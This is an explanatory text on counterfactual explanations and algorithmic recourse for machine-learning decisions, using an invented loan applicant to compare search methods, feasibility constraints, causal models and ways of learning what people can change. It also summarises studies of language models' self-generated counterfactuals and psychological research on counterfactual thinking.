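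For the invented applicant, the solver finds a counterfactual within a distance of 2 and proves that none exists within 1. MACE then keeps halving the gap between the two bounds. Bounds of 1.5 and 1.25 succeed, while 1.125 and 1.1875 fail, so after six calls to the solver the distance to the closest counterfactual, which is actually 1.2, must lie between 1.1875 and 1.25. If distances run from 0 to 1, ten calls are enough to find the smallest distance to within 0.001, and 17 calls to within 0.00001.

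The calls can be slow. Karimi and colleagues generated explanations for 500 cases with each combination of model, dataset and distance. Decision trees and forests mostly took between 5 seconds and a minute per explanation. A neural network with only two layers of ten neurons took between one minute and three hours according to the text, but the table of results includes an average of 34,101 seconds, about nine and a half hours, for the census data with the absolute distance and a tolerance of 0.001.

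The tolerance also matters more than it seems to. Schleich and Zhang ran GeCo and MACE on 5,000 cases from the credit and census data, using a single decision tree as the model. Both always found a counterfactual. GeCo took less than 0.3 seconds on average, about a twentieth of MACE's time, and its counterfactuals were closer on average. GeCo could find closer ones, even though only MACE comes with a proof, because MACE was running with a tolerance of 0.001 and the closest counterfactuals in the credit data are often less than 0.001 away. In Karimi and colleagues' own results for a decision tree on the credit data, MACE's distance averaged 34% of the distance to the nearest real case with another outcome when the tolerance was 0.001, and 4% when it was 0.00001.

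#### When exact search is hard

The difficulty of finding the exact answer depends on the model. For a linear score, the division at the start of this section is enough. In a single decision tree, every endpoint corresponds to a box in the feature space, such as incomes above £35,000 with card debt below £2,000, so a program can measure the distance to each approved box and pick the nearest.

Searching a forest is much harder than searching a single tree. A tree that asks five questions in a row has up to 32 endpoints, so 100 such trees have up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of endpoints, most of them contradictory. Forests can also encode logic puzzles made up of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Each condition becomes a small tree that votes yes when the condition holds, and the forest also includes trees that always vote no, one fewer than the number of conditions. The majority vote is then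 yes only if every condition holds, so anyone who finds a counterfactual, even a distant one, has solved the puzzle. Solving puzzles of this kind is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, and no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every case.

Forests trained on real data are rarely this difficult. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) uses integer programming, a technique for minimising a quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Its program, OCEAN, has yes-or-no variables for whether the counterfactual goes left or right at each level of each tree. Further constraints ensure that one set of feature values fits all those turns and that the desired outcome wins the vote. A commercial solver then splits the possibilities into groups, calculates a lower limit on the distance within each group, and discards any group whose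 limit exceeds the best distance found so far. When no groups remain, the solver has proved that no counterfactual is closer than the best one it found.

Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with MACE and with feature tweaking, a heuristic that tries alternative paths through each tree. They used each method to explain 20 cases per dataset, on forests of 100 trees with at most five levels. The figures marked × give the total distance as a multiple of the smallest possible distance.

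| Dataset | Feature tweaking | MACE | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 15.9×, 3.0 s | 1.1×, 20.6 s | 1.0×, 1.2 s |
| Credit card default | 10.2×, 29.4 s | 1.2×, 41.3 s | 1.0×, 1.3 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 4.5×, 22.7 s | 1.0×, 15.8 s | 1.0×, 0.5 s |
| German credit | 4.8×, 16.3 s | 1.0×, 19.0 s | 1.0×, 1.2 s |
| Online news | 31.7×, 10.1 s | over 900 s | 1.0×, 3.0 s |
| Phishing sites | 1.4×, 11.0 s | over 900 s | 1.0×, 0.5 s |
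| Spam | none found | over 900 s | 1.0×, 2.7 s |
| Student performance | none found | over 900 s | 1.0×, 1.1 s |

Errors like those of feature tweaking would matter to the person receiving the explanation. If the counterfactual were ten times as far away as necessary, the invented applicant would be told to raise their income by £120,000 instead of £12,000. Because the size of the error varies from case to case, some people would also be told to change far more than others in a similar position.

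Newer solvers have made exact search faster still. Raevskaya and Lehtonen (2025) wrote the problem for a solver that takes required conditions, such as the desired outcome winning the vote, and optional conditions that carry a penalty if broken. Leaving a feature unchanged satisfies its optional conditions, while changing it breaks some of them, and the penalties add up to the distance. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) extended this method to more types of ensemble and introduced their own, CPCF, which relies on the fact that a forest only compares features with thresholds. If no tree has an income threshold between £35,000 and £42,000, changing income within that range doesn't affect the prediction, so the solver only has to choose among ranges.

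Khouna and colleagues ran 2,500 searches over ten datasets for each of three types of ensemble, with a limit of 15 minutes per search. Raevskaya and Lehtonen's method was fastest for forests in which each tree casts one whole vote. CPCF was fastest when trees give confidence scores instead, as they do in the most widely used software. For those forests, its median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds depending on the dataset, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Both methods proved their answers optimal in more than 99% of searches. OCEAN looks slower here than in 2021 partly because Khouna and colleagues counted the time taken to set up the problem, which earlier studies usually left out. Without that time, the two methods are about equally fast.

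Exact methods still have a problem at the boundary. If a tree approves only incomes above £42,000, it rejects £42,000 itself, and there is no smallest income that it approves. Parmentier and Vidal therefore require a small step past each threshold, and Khouna and colleagues require the desired outcome to win by a small margin.

Exact search also helps when people disagree about what "closest" means. OCEAN and CPCF both accept a separate weight for each feature, and OCEAN also allows different weights for increases and decreases. The applicant's sister might give savings a higher weight than the loan officer does and get a different explanation. If the search is exact, the difference comes from their weights or from a tie, but if it uses random starts or random samples, the difference might be due to chance.

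### Starting from a real case

Another approach is to look for a real applicant instead of searching through imaginary ones. The nearest unlike neighbour is the closest case in the data that received a different prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes this as a baseline for counterfactual explanation, and NICE, an algorithm by Brughmans and colleagues, as an improvement on it. NICE uses only neighbours whose outcome the model predicted correctly. It then copies the neighbour's values into the original point one feature at a time, choosing at each step the value that most improves the model's score, and stops when the prediction changes.

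Suppose the nearest approved applicant has an income of £38,000, savings of £5,000, card debt of £3,000 and two years in her job. Copying her income raises the invented applicant's score from −0.6 to −0.2. Copying her savings as well raises it to 0.1, which is enough for approval. The explanation is therefore an income of £38,000 with savings of £5,000. Its distance is 2.0 MADs, compared with 1.2 for the closest counterfactual. Savings of £4,000 would be enough, but NICE can only change a feature to the neighbour's value.

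NICE always finds an answer as long as the data contain at least one suitable neighbour, because in the worst case it copies all of that neighbour's values. It works with any model, and the number of model runs grows at most with the square of the number of features. Brughmans and colleagues had customs fraud in mind, where officers check many cases a minute and can't wait for a solver. They produced 160,000 explanations with ten algorithms, including four versions of NICE, on 40 datasets. NICE outperformed the others on sparsity, proximity and plausibility, though no single version was best at all three. They left MACE out of the comparison, partly because it was slow, so the results don't show how far NICE's answers were from the closest possible counterfactuals.

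Karimi and colleagues' results suggest how much farther away a counterfactual can be when a search returns the nearest real case without refining it. With a decision tree and the absolute distance, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 81% closer than the nearest real case in the census data and 96% closer in the credit data. They were only 5% closer in the COMPAS data on reoffending, which describes 5,278 people with just five features. Most of those features have only a few possible values, so a real person is usually close by.

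| Method | What it needs | Certain to find an answer? | Provably the closest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's loop | A model with useful gradients | No | Not in general |
| Growing Spheres | The ability to run the model | No | No |
| GeCo | The ability to run the model, and a dataset | No | No |
| MACE | The model as a logical formula | Yes, given enough time | Yes, within a tolerance |
| OCEAN, CPCF | The thresholds and votes of every tree | Yes, given enough time | Yes |
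| NICE | The ability to run the model, and its training data | Yes, if there is a suitable neighbour | No |

For tree ensembles of ordinary size, there is now little reason to accept a counterfactual that might be far from the closest, unless the explanation has to appear almost instantly or the lender won't reveal the model. But MACE needed hours for a neural network with 20 neurons, so explaining a larger network generally requires a method without a guarantee.

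### Counterfactuals for text

For text, distance is usually the number of words that must be deleted, inserted or replaced to change the model's answer. Like counting changed features, this ignores the size of each change. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review is one edit, and so is replacing it with "poor". Another option is to convert the original and edited texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure the distance between those lists.

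*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* describes two common ways of producing counterfactuals for text. In one, a program swaps keywords and reruns the model after each swap. In the other, a separate language model proposes rewritten versions. With either method, it is hard to establish that an edit is the smallest, because there are so many to check. A 100-word review in which each word could be replaced by any of 20,000 others has 2 million possible one-word edits and about 2 trillion two-word edits.

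A large language model can also offer a counterfactual for its own prediction when asked what change to the input would have led it to predict something else. To find out how good these answers are, one study used three tasks small enough to check completely, each with two to four features: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. The researchers wrote out every combination of the features in words, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and asked each model for a prediction on every one. That gave them the model's whole decision boundary and the true closest counterfactual for every case. They then asked the model for its own counterfactual and tested it in a fresh conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

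They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid answers, but the changes were much too large. o3's counterfactuals were valid every time in all three tasks, but they overshot the closest one by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such a house will certainly cost more, but the user learns almost nothing about the point at which the model's prediction changes.

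When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes too small to alter the prediction. Average validity in the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals still worked, although those that did were within 1% or 2% of the closest. Across all models and tasks, the models found the closest counterfactual 2.9% of the time with the simple request and 14.9% of the time with the request for the smallest change. No model exceeded 32% in any task.

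In further experiments, the researchers found that unstable predictions, which would leave the question without a fixed answer, didn't explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's failures on the income task. When they reworded the task in 50 ways, 91% of the model's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Difficulty calculating distance didn't fully explain the poor counterfactuals either. Some models chose the closest of four options only 58% to 72% of the time, but o3 was right in all 1,000 trials and still produced poor counterfactuals.

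DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces suggest a third cause. In 30 examples from the house task, the model compared distances sensibly but never tried to predict what it would itself say about the altered house. It often wrote as if some other model were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers, with a six-step plan, raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that models lack this skill because training never rewards them for predicting how they would behave in a separate conversation.

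The seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better, although the more capable of the seven were not clearly better at the task. A program can also find the closest counterfactual without relying on the language model's self-knowledge. It treats the model like any other classifier, runs it on each candidate in a fresh conversation, and keeps the smallest edit that changes the answer. The researchers did this for every case when they mapped the decision boundaries, using fewer than 2,000 questions per task.

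## How to rule out changes that nobody could make

With the MAD-scaled distance, the closest counterfactual for the invented applicant has her spending six more years in her job. She can't speed that up, and with another model the same search could return a counterfactual in which she is ten years younger. The usual remedy is to limit which features may change and how. Some limits depend on the person, such as family ties that keep someone in one city, but many apply to everyone.

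### Kinds of feature

In their survey, Karimi and colleagues divide features into those a person can change directly, those that change only as a result of other features, and those that never change. Some features in the first group can change in only one direction.

| Kind of feature | Examples | What the search may do |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Birthplace, race | Keep the original value |
| One-way | Age, having a doctorate | Move it in the possible direction only |
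| Actionable | Bank balance, card debt | Change it directly |
| Changes only through others | Credit score | Update it when its causes change |

Nobody can set their own credit score, but paying debts on time will raise it. If the software treats the score as immutable, it misses this route to approval. If it treats the score as actionable, it may recommend a 40-point increase without naming any action that would raise the score.

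Other limits involve two features at once. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the examples of a person who can't apply for credit while on a temporary visa, and a patient who can have heart surgery only after medicine has brought her blood pressure under control.

Years in a job don't fit neatly into any row. They go up by one each year without any effort and fall to 0 when somebody changes employer. Some researchers would count waiting as an action, but if the lender excludes this feature, the closest counterfactual becomes raising her income to £42,000, a distance of 1.5 MADs.

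### Action sets and percentile costs

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build such limits into the search:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the original point, a is a list of changes, one for each feature, and +1 means approval. The action set A(x) contains every a that a person at x could carry out. The only change allowed to an immutable feature is zero. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and someone with five credit cards can go down to three but not to 0.5.

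The method is for linear models, such as the invented lender's. It divides the permitted changes into a grid of values and passes the problem to an integer-programming solver. In the researchers' tests, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the smallest change that would work or prove that none would.

A proof of this kind depends on the limits someone chose. Suppose the lender deducts 2 points for any past loan default and the applicant has one, so she needs 2.6 more points. If the action set allows up to £20,000 more income, up to £6,000 more savings and full repayment of her card debt, she can gain at most 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 points, so she has no recourse. Without the limit on income, a £52,000 rise in income would be enough. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, because a wildly unrealistic change will still have a noticeably high cost.

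They measure cost in percentiles. If Qⱼ(v) is the share of the population whose value for feature j is at most v, the cost of an action is its largest percentile shift:

cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

If the cheapest action costs 0.25, every successful action moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. To draw up lists of options for applicants, Ustun and colleagues use another cost, which makes a step harder the higher up the scale it starts. For features that have to rise, it is:

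cost = Σⱼ log[(1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ))]

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would give every increase a negative cost. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has a cost of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for moving from the 90th to the 95th.

Ustun and colleagues used the largest percentile shift to check several credit models. On records of 30,000 credit card holders, they gradually strengthened a penalty that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but some people could no longer gain approval through any change open to them, and the median shift the others needed rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The main cause was an immutable feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest recording only recent defaults, so that people can recover.

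In another test, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on a sample of all ages and a second on the same sample without anyone under 35. For young adults, the median cost of approval was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The test also shows how easily a bad change can get into an action set. They counted every feature as actionable except age and number of dependents, so the options for one 28-year-old include reducing her number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, and increasing her number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. She can't undo a late payment, and no lender would want to advise her to make another.

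### Forbidding a change or penalising it

A search can also discourage a change without forbidding it, by giving that change more weight in the distance. If the lender multiplies the years-in-job part of the distance by 1.5, six more years count as 1.8 instead of 1.2. The £12,000 rise in income then becomes the closest counterfactual, as it did when the lender excluded years in the job.

The two approaches give different answers once other options run out. Suppose nobody in the applicant's line of work can get a raise of more than £10,000. That raise adds 0.5 points, and she needs 0.1 more. One more year in the job now counts as 0.30 and £1,000 more in savings as 0.33, so the search chooses the extra year. If the extra year were banned, the search would choose the savings.

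It makes sense to penalize hard changes and ban impossible ones. A ban can leave no counterfactual, which is useful to know because it means the person has no recourse under the model.

*Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) shows how much it can matter to ban impossible changes. In a test on 500 cases from a German credit dataset, a solver was required to leave immutable features alone and move one-way features only in the right direction. It found a valid counterfactual in 99.4% of cases, and none existed for the rest. DiCE, which the paper describes as relying on a variety of options instead of strict conditions, found valid counterfactuals in 99.2% of cases, but only 3.4% of cases had one that met both requirements.

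### Letting the effects of an action spread

Bans and penalties still leave the assumption that a person can change one feature while all the others stay the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore search over interventions, which are actions that set the value of one or more features, and use a structural causal model to calculate the resulting values of the others. The model consists of a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and an equation for each feature that has causes.

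Suppose each extra £1,000 of income adds £200 to the applicant's savings. The equation is savings = 0.2 × income + u, where u covers everything about her savings that her income doesn't explain. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Find u from her present situation. With an income of 30 and savings of 2, it is 2 − 6 = −4.
2. Set her income to a new value.
3. Recalculate her savings with the same u, and run the lender's model on the result.

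Each extra £1,000 of income now adds 0.05 points directly and 0.02 through savings, or 0.07 in total. She needs 0.6 points, and 0.6 / 0.07 = 8.57, so a rise of about £8,570 is enough, rather than £12,000. Her savings grow by about £1,710 as a result.

The new point is farther from the original than the £42,000 counterfactual, at 1.64 MADs instead of 1.5, because two features have moved. But she only has to change her income, by 1.07 MADs. This is why Karimi and colleagues minimise the size of the change a person has to make instead of the distance to the result. They prove that making the changes in a counterfactual explanation generally leads to the point it describes only if those changes affect no other features.

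If the raise comes from a new employer, she also loses her year in the job and needs a raise of £10,000 instead. Karimi and colleagues mention actions like this, which change both income and length of employment, but leave them to later work. Effects also take time. A raise doesn't increase savings on the day it begins, and Beretta proposes counting that delay as part of the effort a change requires.

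An intervention can add to a feature's usual causes instead of replacing them. If the applicant borrows from her family to increase her savings, she can still save part of her pay as well. Karimi and colleagues' method allows for both kinds of intervention, because some actions can only add to what is already happening. For example, taking insulin doesn't switch off the processes that regulate insulin in a patient's body.

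A test on German credit data compared an ordinary search with one that uses causal equations. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary search's advice was to wait six years. The causal search's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less credit, which the cost function rated as 42% less effort. For 50 people whom the model had rated as bad risks, the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. However, the causal equations were estimated by linear regression and then treated as correct, so these figures show how much effort people would save if the equations were right.

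#### When the causal model is wrong

Suppose the applicant gets her £8,570 raise but spends all of it on higher rent. Her savings stay at £2,000, so her score is −0.17 and the lender refuses her. The advice failed because the equation linking her income to her savings was wrong.

Ignoring causes can also understate the change she needs. If each extra £1,000 of income led her to take on £100 more card debt, it would add only 0.03 points to her score. The £12,000 raise from the ordinary explanation would then leave her at −0.24, and she would need £20,000. Karimi and colleagues point out that advice taken straight from a counterfactual explanation still relies on a causal assumption, that the features don't affect one another or that a person can hold the others fixed without effort.

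Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true causal equations. Observational data alone can't identify those equations, because different causal models can fit the same data. The researchers therefore look for actions that will probably work, and propose two ways to estimate the probability that an action will succeed. One averages over many equations that fit the data. The other needs only the causal graph, and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. In their experiments, both gave more reliable advice than methods that relied on a single set of equations.

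Wachter and colleagues did not use a causal model because an accurate one is hard to build and explain. But they thought counterfactuals from such a model might eventually help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would move a patient out of a high-risk group.

### Staying close to real cases

A counterfactual can satisfy every rule about single features and still describe a person unlike anyone in the data. Plausibility limits exclude such combinations, but the other limits are still needed. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa. A student with the same record and another birthplace is plausible, but the applicant can't change where she was born.

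#### Paths through the data

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue in *FACE* that the whole route to a counterfactual should be plausible, as well as the counterfactual itself. Their example is a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary, which may be hard without gaining skills first.

FACE links cases in the data that are close together. The length of a link is the distance between its two cases multiplied by −log(p), where p, between 0 and 1, is the estimated density of the data halfway along the link. A step of size 1 has a length of 0.69 where p is 0.5 and 4.6 where p is 0.01, so the shortest path may take a long detour around regions with few cases. A standard route-finding algorithm finds the shortest path to a case for which the model predicts the desired outcome with enough confidence. Deleting the links that involve a particular change rules it out.

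Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of other zeros. They left tests on changing real-world data to future work, so it is unclear whether people move along such paths. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE and scores a path by adding up the negative log-likelihood of the points along it, weighted by length.

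Each point on a FACE path is a different person, so the path can lead to a change that no individual could make. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) point out in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* that a path to being three years younger can pass through many people who are one and two years younger. Poyiadzi and colleagues call rules about features like age essential, but someone has to add them by hand.

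#### Likelihood thresholds

Němeček and colleagues instead require the counterfactual to be likely enough. They estimate its likelihood with a sum-product network, which starts with a distribution for each feature, multiplies distributions where groups of features vary independently, and takes weighted averages where the population is a mixture of different types. The solver can handle the network if it replaces each weighted average with its largest term. This approximation changed the log-likelihood by at most about 3% on average.

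One version of the method requires the counterfactual to be at least as likely as the median case in the training data. This is demanding, since about half of the real people in the data would fail it.

#### Causal penalties

Checking that a change leads to a likely result doesn't rule out impossible changes. Mahajan and colleagues give the example of advising someone to get a master's degree without getting any older. Many people of that age have one, so the result is plausible, but the advice is impossible to follow because earning a degree takes time.

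One solution is to change how distance is measured. For a feature with no known causes, the distance is the change from its original value, as usual. For a feature with known causes, it is the difference between the new value and the value predicted from those causes. For example, if an applicant's income rises but her savings don't, the distance includes the gap between her savings and what her new income would predict.

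Oddly, this penalty can be above zero before the applicant changes anything. Suppose the equation predicts that savings are a fifth of income, which is £6,000 for the applicant. She has £2,000, so her penalty is already 4/3 ≈ 1.3 MADs. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera also object that the penalty discourages direct action on any feature that has causes, such as paying money into savings, and favours changes to features without causes, which are often things like age and birthplace.

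Mahajan and colleagues penalise violations of simple rules when they lack the equations. For example, age can't fall, and more education means greater age. They tested their methods on census data that they had selected so that high earners tended to be younger, which makes a search more likely to lower a person's age. A rival method that relied on likelihood followed the rules only about 40% of the time, and never on a small simulated dataset. Mahajan and colleagues' methods did better on all three datasets they tried. One version learned the age rule from yes-or-no labels on examples, and followed it nearly 80% of the time with 100 labels.

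#### FCx

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines most of these limits. It trains a neural network to turn each case into a counterfactual, and copies the immutable features back in unchanged. The training penalises broken rules, large distances, the number of features changed, and counterfactuals that are far from their neighbours. The training also uses a causal graph, which an algorithm finds in the data by testing which features are still related when others are held constant.

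The penalty based on this graph pushes the correlation between features with no direct link towards zero, which can contradict the graph. If income affects savings and savings affect home ownership, income and home ownership will usually be correlated, although no arrow joins them.

In every experiment, all of the FCx counterfactuals received the desired prediction. On Folktables, a large census dataset, 91.0% satisfied the rule that age can't fall. When the researchers trained for the rule linking age and education instead, 84.3% satisfied it. The figures for Mahajan and colleagues' method were 81.3% and 68.0%. But on the older Adult census data, only 74.9% of FCx counterfactuals satisfied the age rule, so about a quarter made the person younger. Markou and colleagues say FCx guarantees feasibility, but a penalty during training can't guarantee it. A strict condition on age, like those in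 Ustun and colleagues' action sets, would have prevented all of the age violations.

### What the limits cost in distance

Limiting the search can only leave the closest counterfactual unchanged or replace it with one farther away. The table shows this for the invented applicant. For the likelihood threshold, suppose almost nobody earning more than £40,000 has less than £3,000 in savings, so the threshold excludes such people. For FACE, suppose the path ends at the real applicant from the NICE example.

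| Limit | Counterfactual | Distance in MADs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Six more years in the job | 1.20 |
| Years in job excluded | Income of £42,000 | 1.50 |
| Years in job excluded, plus a likelihood threshold | Income of £40,000 and savings of £3,000 | 1.58 |
| Years in job excluded, and income raises savings | Income of £38,570 and savings of £3,710 | 1.64 (1.07 for the action) |
| Must be a real case at the end of a path | Income of £38,000, savings of £5,000, card debt of £3,000 and two years in the job | 3.20 |

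Němeček and colleagues measured the size of the changes on real data. They also used the MAD-scaled absolute distance, and gave the solver two minutes for each case. They ran two versions of FACE, so its results are given as a range.

| Dataset | Distance without threshold | Distance with threshold | Solved with threshold | Distance with FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 5.9 | 11.0 | 60.0% | 14.9–15.0 |
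| Adult census | 5.8 | 9.7 | 90.6% | 14.3–15.2 |
| German credit | 4.4 | 4.4 | 99.4% | 18.4–18.6 |

The threshold nearly doubled the distance on the first dataset and increased it by about two thirds on the second. On the German data, it didn't increase the distance but made the counterfactuals much more likely. FACE's counterfactuals were farther away on all three datasets, as expected, since it can only return real cases.

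These averages don't all cover the same people, because each method failed on different cases. With the threshold, the solver ran out of time on 40% of the Give Me Some Credit cases. If those were the people farthest from any typical approved case, the true average with the threshold on that dataset is higher than the table shows.

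## How to find out what recipients believe they can change

The limits in the last section came from developers, datasets and causal models, none of which provides much information about an individual applicant's circumstances. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rejected borrower who receives a software recommendation to cut her monthly spending. The advice is reasonable for the average customer, but she has high medical bills because of a recent illness. Her file doesn't include this information, so the lender would have to ask her.

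Wachter and colleagues left the choice of distance to later work. They said it might depend on the individual's capabilities, among other things, but proposed no way to find out what those capabilities are.

### Possible, believed possible, easy and wanted

"Can you change your income?" combines four questions: whether the applicant's income can in fact change, whether she believes it can, how much effort she expects the change to take, and whether she would want to make it.

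The answers can all differ. Suppose the invented applicant thinks her employer's pay scale stops at £36,000. The employer has just added a higher grade, so she could earn £42,000, although she believes she can't. She could pay off £3,000 of card debt this week by selling her car, which would take little effort, but she would rather keep it. She expects saving to be slow and unpleasant, but she still wants the savings.

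Other recipients have different beliefs or want the explanation for a different purpose. A bank analyst who has read thousands of files may think that large raises and new savings habits are both rare, and that people in the applicant's position usually manage to pay off a card. An auditor looking for discrimination wants the search to be free to alter years in the job, whether or not the applicant can change them, because a lender that rewards long service may disadvantage people who took time out to raise children.

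| Recipient | What the search may change | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Income up to £36,000, and savings | Income of £36,000 and savings of £5,000 |
| Bank analyst | Card debt | Card debt of £1,000 |
| Auditor | Everything | Seven years in the job |

All three explanations are true of the same refusal, and all three use the MAD-scaled distance.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a person might report into hard constraints, which are the features she can't act on, and soft constraints, which are how far she could move the others and how difficult that would be. Range and difficulty are separate. For example, she might be able to raise her income easily, but only by 10%, and her savings by 50%, but with great difficulty. However, the scheme combines effort and preference in one score, and it doesn't distinguish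 between what is possible and what she thinks is possible.

### Which facts people undo in imagination

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied which facts people alter when they imagine how things could have turned out otherwise. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) call a feature mutable if people readily imagine it being different, and propose that an alternative seems close to reality when altering mutable features is enough to produce it. A traveller who reaches the gate just after the plane has left will say she almost caught it, but one who is half an hour late won't. This is a kind of distance function, though "mutable" describes what people readily imagine changing, not what they could change.

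One experiment used a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager runs a red light and hits his car. In one version, he left work at the usual time but took an unusual route home along the shore. In the other, he took his usual route but left early. Participants had to complete the family's thought, "If only…". In more than 80% of the answers that mentioned the time or the route, participants changed whichever was unusual back to normal, and hardly anyone imagined him avoiding the crash by taking an unusual route.

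Control, like habit, affects which events people undo when they imagine how things could have gone differently. McCloy and Byrne (2000), in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, start from the finding that people undo events somebody could have controlled more than events nobody could. Their first experiment showed that people undo inappropriate controllable actions more than appropriate ones. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) ran two experiments in which a bad outcome had both a cause and an enabling condition. When only one of these was under somebody's control, participants undid that one more often. People also tend to undo actions more than failures to act, and later events more than earlier ones.

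Most of this evidence comes from people reading about somebody else. *Post-decisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, 2007) reports eight studies in which this made a difference. Readers of a story about a failed attempt at a problem imagined the character not choosing to tackle it, while people who had themselves made that choice and failed imagined different features of the problem. A developer who guesses at an applicant's beliefs is in the reader's position. If loans work the same way, the developer would be inclined to undo the applicant's decisions, such as running up card debt, while the applicant would think about the lender's requirements.

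None of these experiments asked people what they could change from now on. Someone with card debt may naturally think "If only I hadn't bought that sofa", but that thought doesn't help them plan. The research is more useful as a warning about how to word the questions. Kahneman and Miller argue that drawing attention to an attribute makes it more mutable, and that the phrasing of a sentence can control which parts seem open to change. For example, "It was your card debt that led to the refusal" presents the refusal as given and invites the applicant to imagine having different debts. If they are right, a form that asks about income first may make income seem easier to change.

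### What the recipient expected

The recipient also has beliefs about the model, and Asher and colleagues hold that an explanation has to repair these when a refusal surprises her. They distinguish incomplete beliefs from mistaken ones. If her beliefs are incomplete, she has left out some features that affect the decision, and the explanation must change one of those while keeping the features she knew about fixed. For example, if she thought the lender looked only at income and savings, she needs to hear that it would have approved her with a card debt of £1,000. She may instead be mistaken about a feature she did consider. If she knew that income mattered but thought £30,000 was plenty, the explanation should tell her that £42,000 would have been enough. Asher and colleagues also require, for fairness, that the explanation reveal any prejudicial factor, such as her sex, that would have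 changed the result.

A lender deciding what to tell an applicant has to ask both what she expected and what she could change, and the answers may point to different features. For example, her surprise might be about her years in the job, which she can't change. Asher and colleagues model the exchange as a game in which the lender has to work out what puzzled the applicant, but they don't test a way of finding this out from real people.

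### Marking, ranking and scoring

The simplest procedure is to have the applicant fill in a form before the software produces any advice. Budde and colleagues describe three versions. In the first, she marks each feature as one she can or can't act on. In the second, she also ranks the ones she can act on by difficulty. In the third, she gives each a difficulty score. No version takes more than one answer per feature, and their two datasets have only four features that anyone could act on.

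They prefer asking beforehand because an applicant who objects to a plan has already received bad advice, and several rounds of objections are tiring. They also assume that people answer truthfully, because lying would only lead to a plan that doesn't suit them. That is a good reason to expect honest answers, but people can still be honestly mistaken. A computer generated the answers in their experiments, so there is no evidence of how accurately people fill in such a form.

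### GAM Coach

A group led by Zijie Wang built an interface that lets people revise their answers as they go. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, designed it for generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. It first shows five plans that would each lead to approval. The user can then set a range of acceptable values for any feature, limit the number of features that change, and choose one of six difficulty levels, each of which multiplies that feature's part of the distance:

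| Very easy | Easy | Neutral | Hard | Very hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × ∞ |

In one illustration, a woman called Eve asks to borrow $15,000, and one of the plans would cut this to $9,000. She sets a minimum of $12,000. She is about to move into a flat she has bought, so she marks changing from renting to a mortgage as very easy. One of the new plans has her take out the mortgage and borrow about $200 less.

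Wang and colleagues tested the interface on 41 crowdworkers, who each chose a rejected applicant from real lending data and pretended to be that person. They took a median of three rounds, or about 15 plans, and an average of 8 minutes and 38 seconds to find a plan they liked. Eight picked one of the original plans, and 33 picked one that reflected their own settings. The study had no control group, so some of the 33 might have been just as happy with five more generic plans.

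The settings varied widely between participants. The loan amount was "very easy" to change in six of the chosen plans and "impossible" in nine. Anyone can request a smaller loan, so the participants who answered "impossible" were presumably expressing a preference or need for the full amount, not a limit on what they could do.

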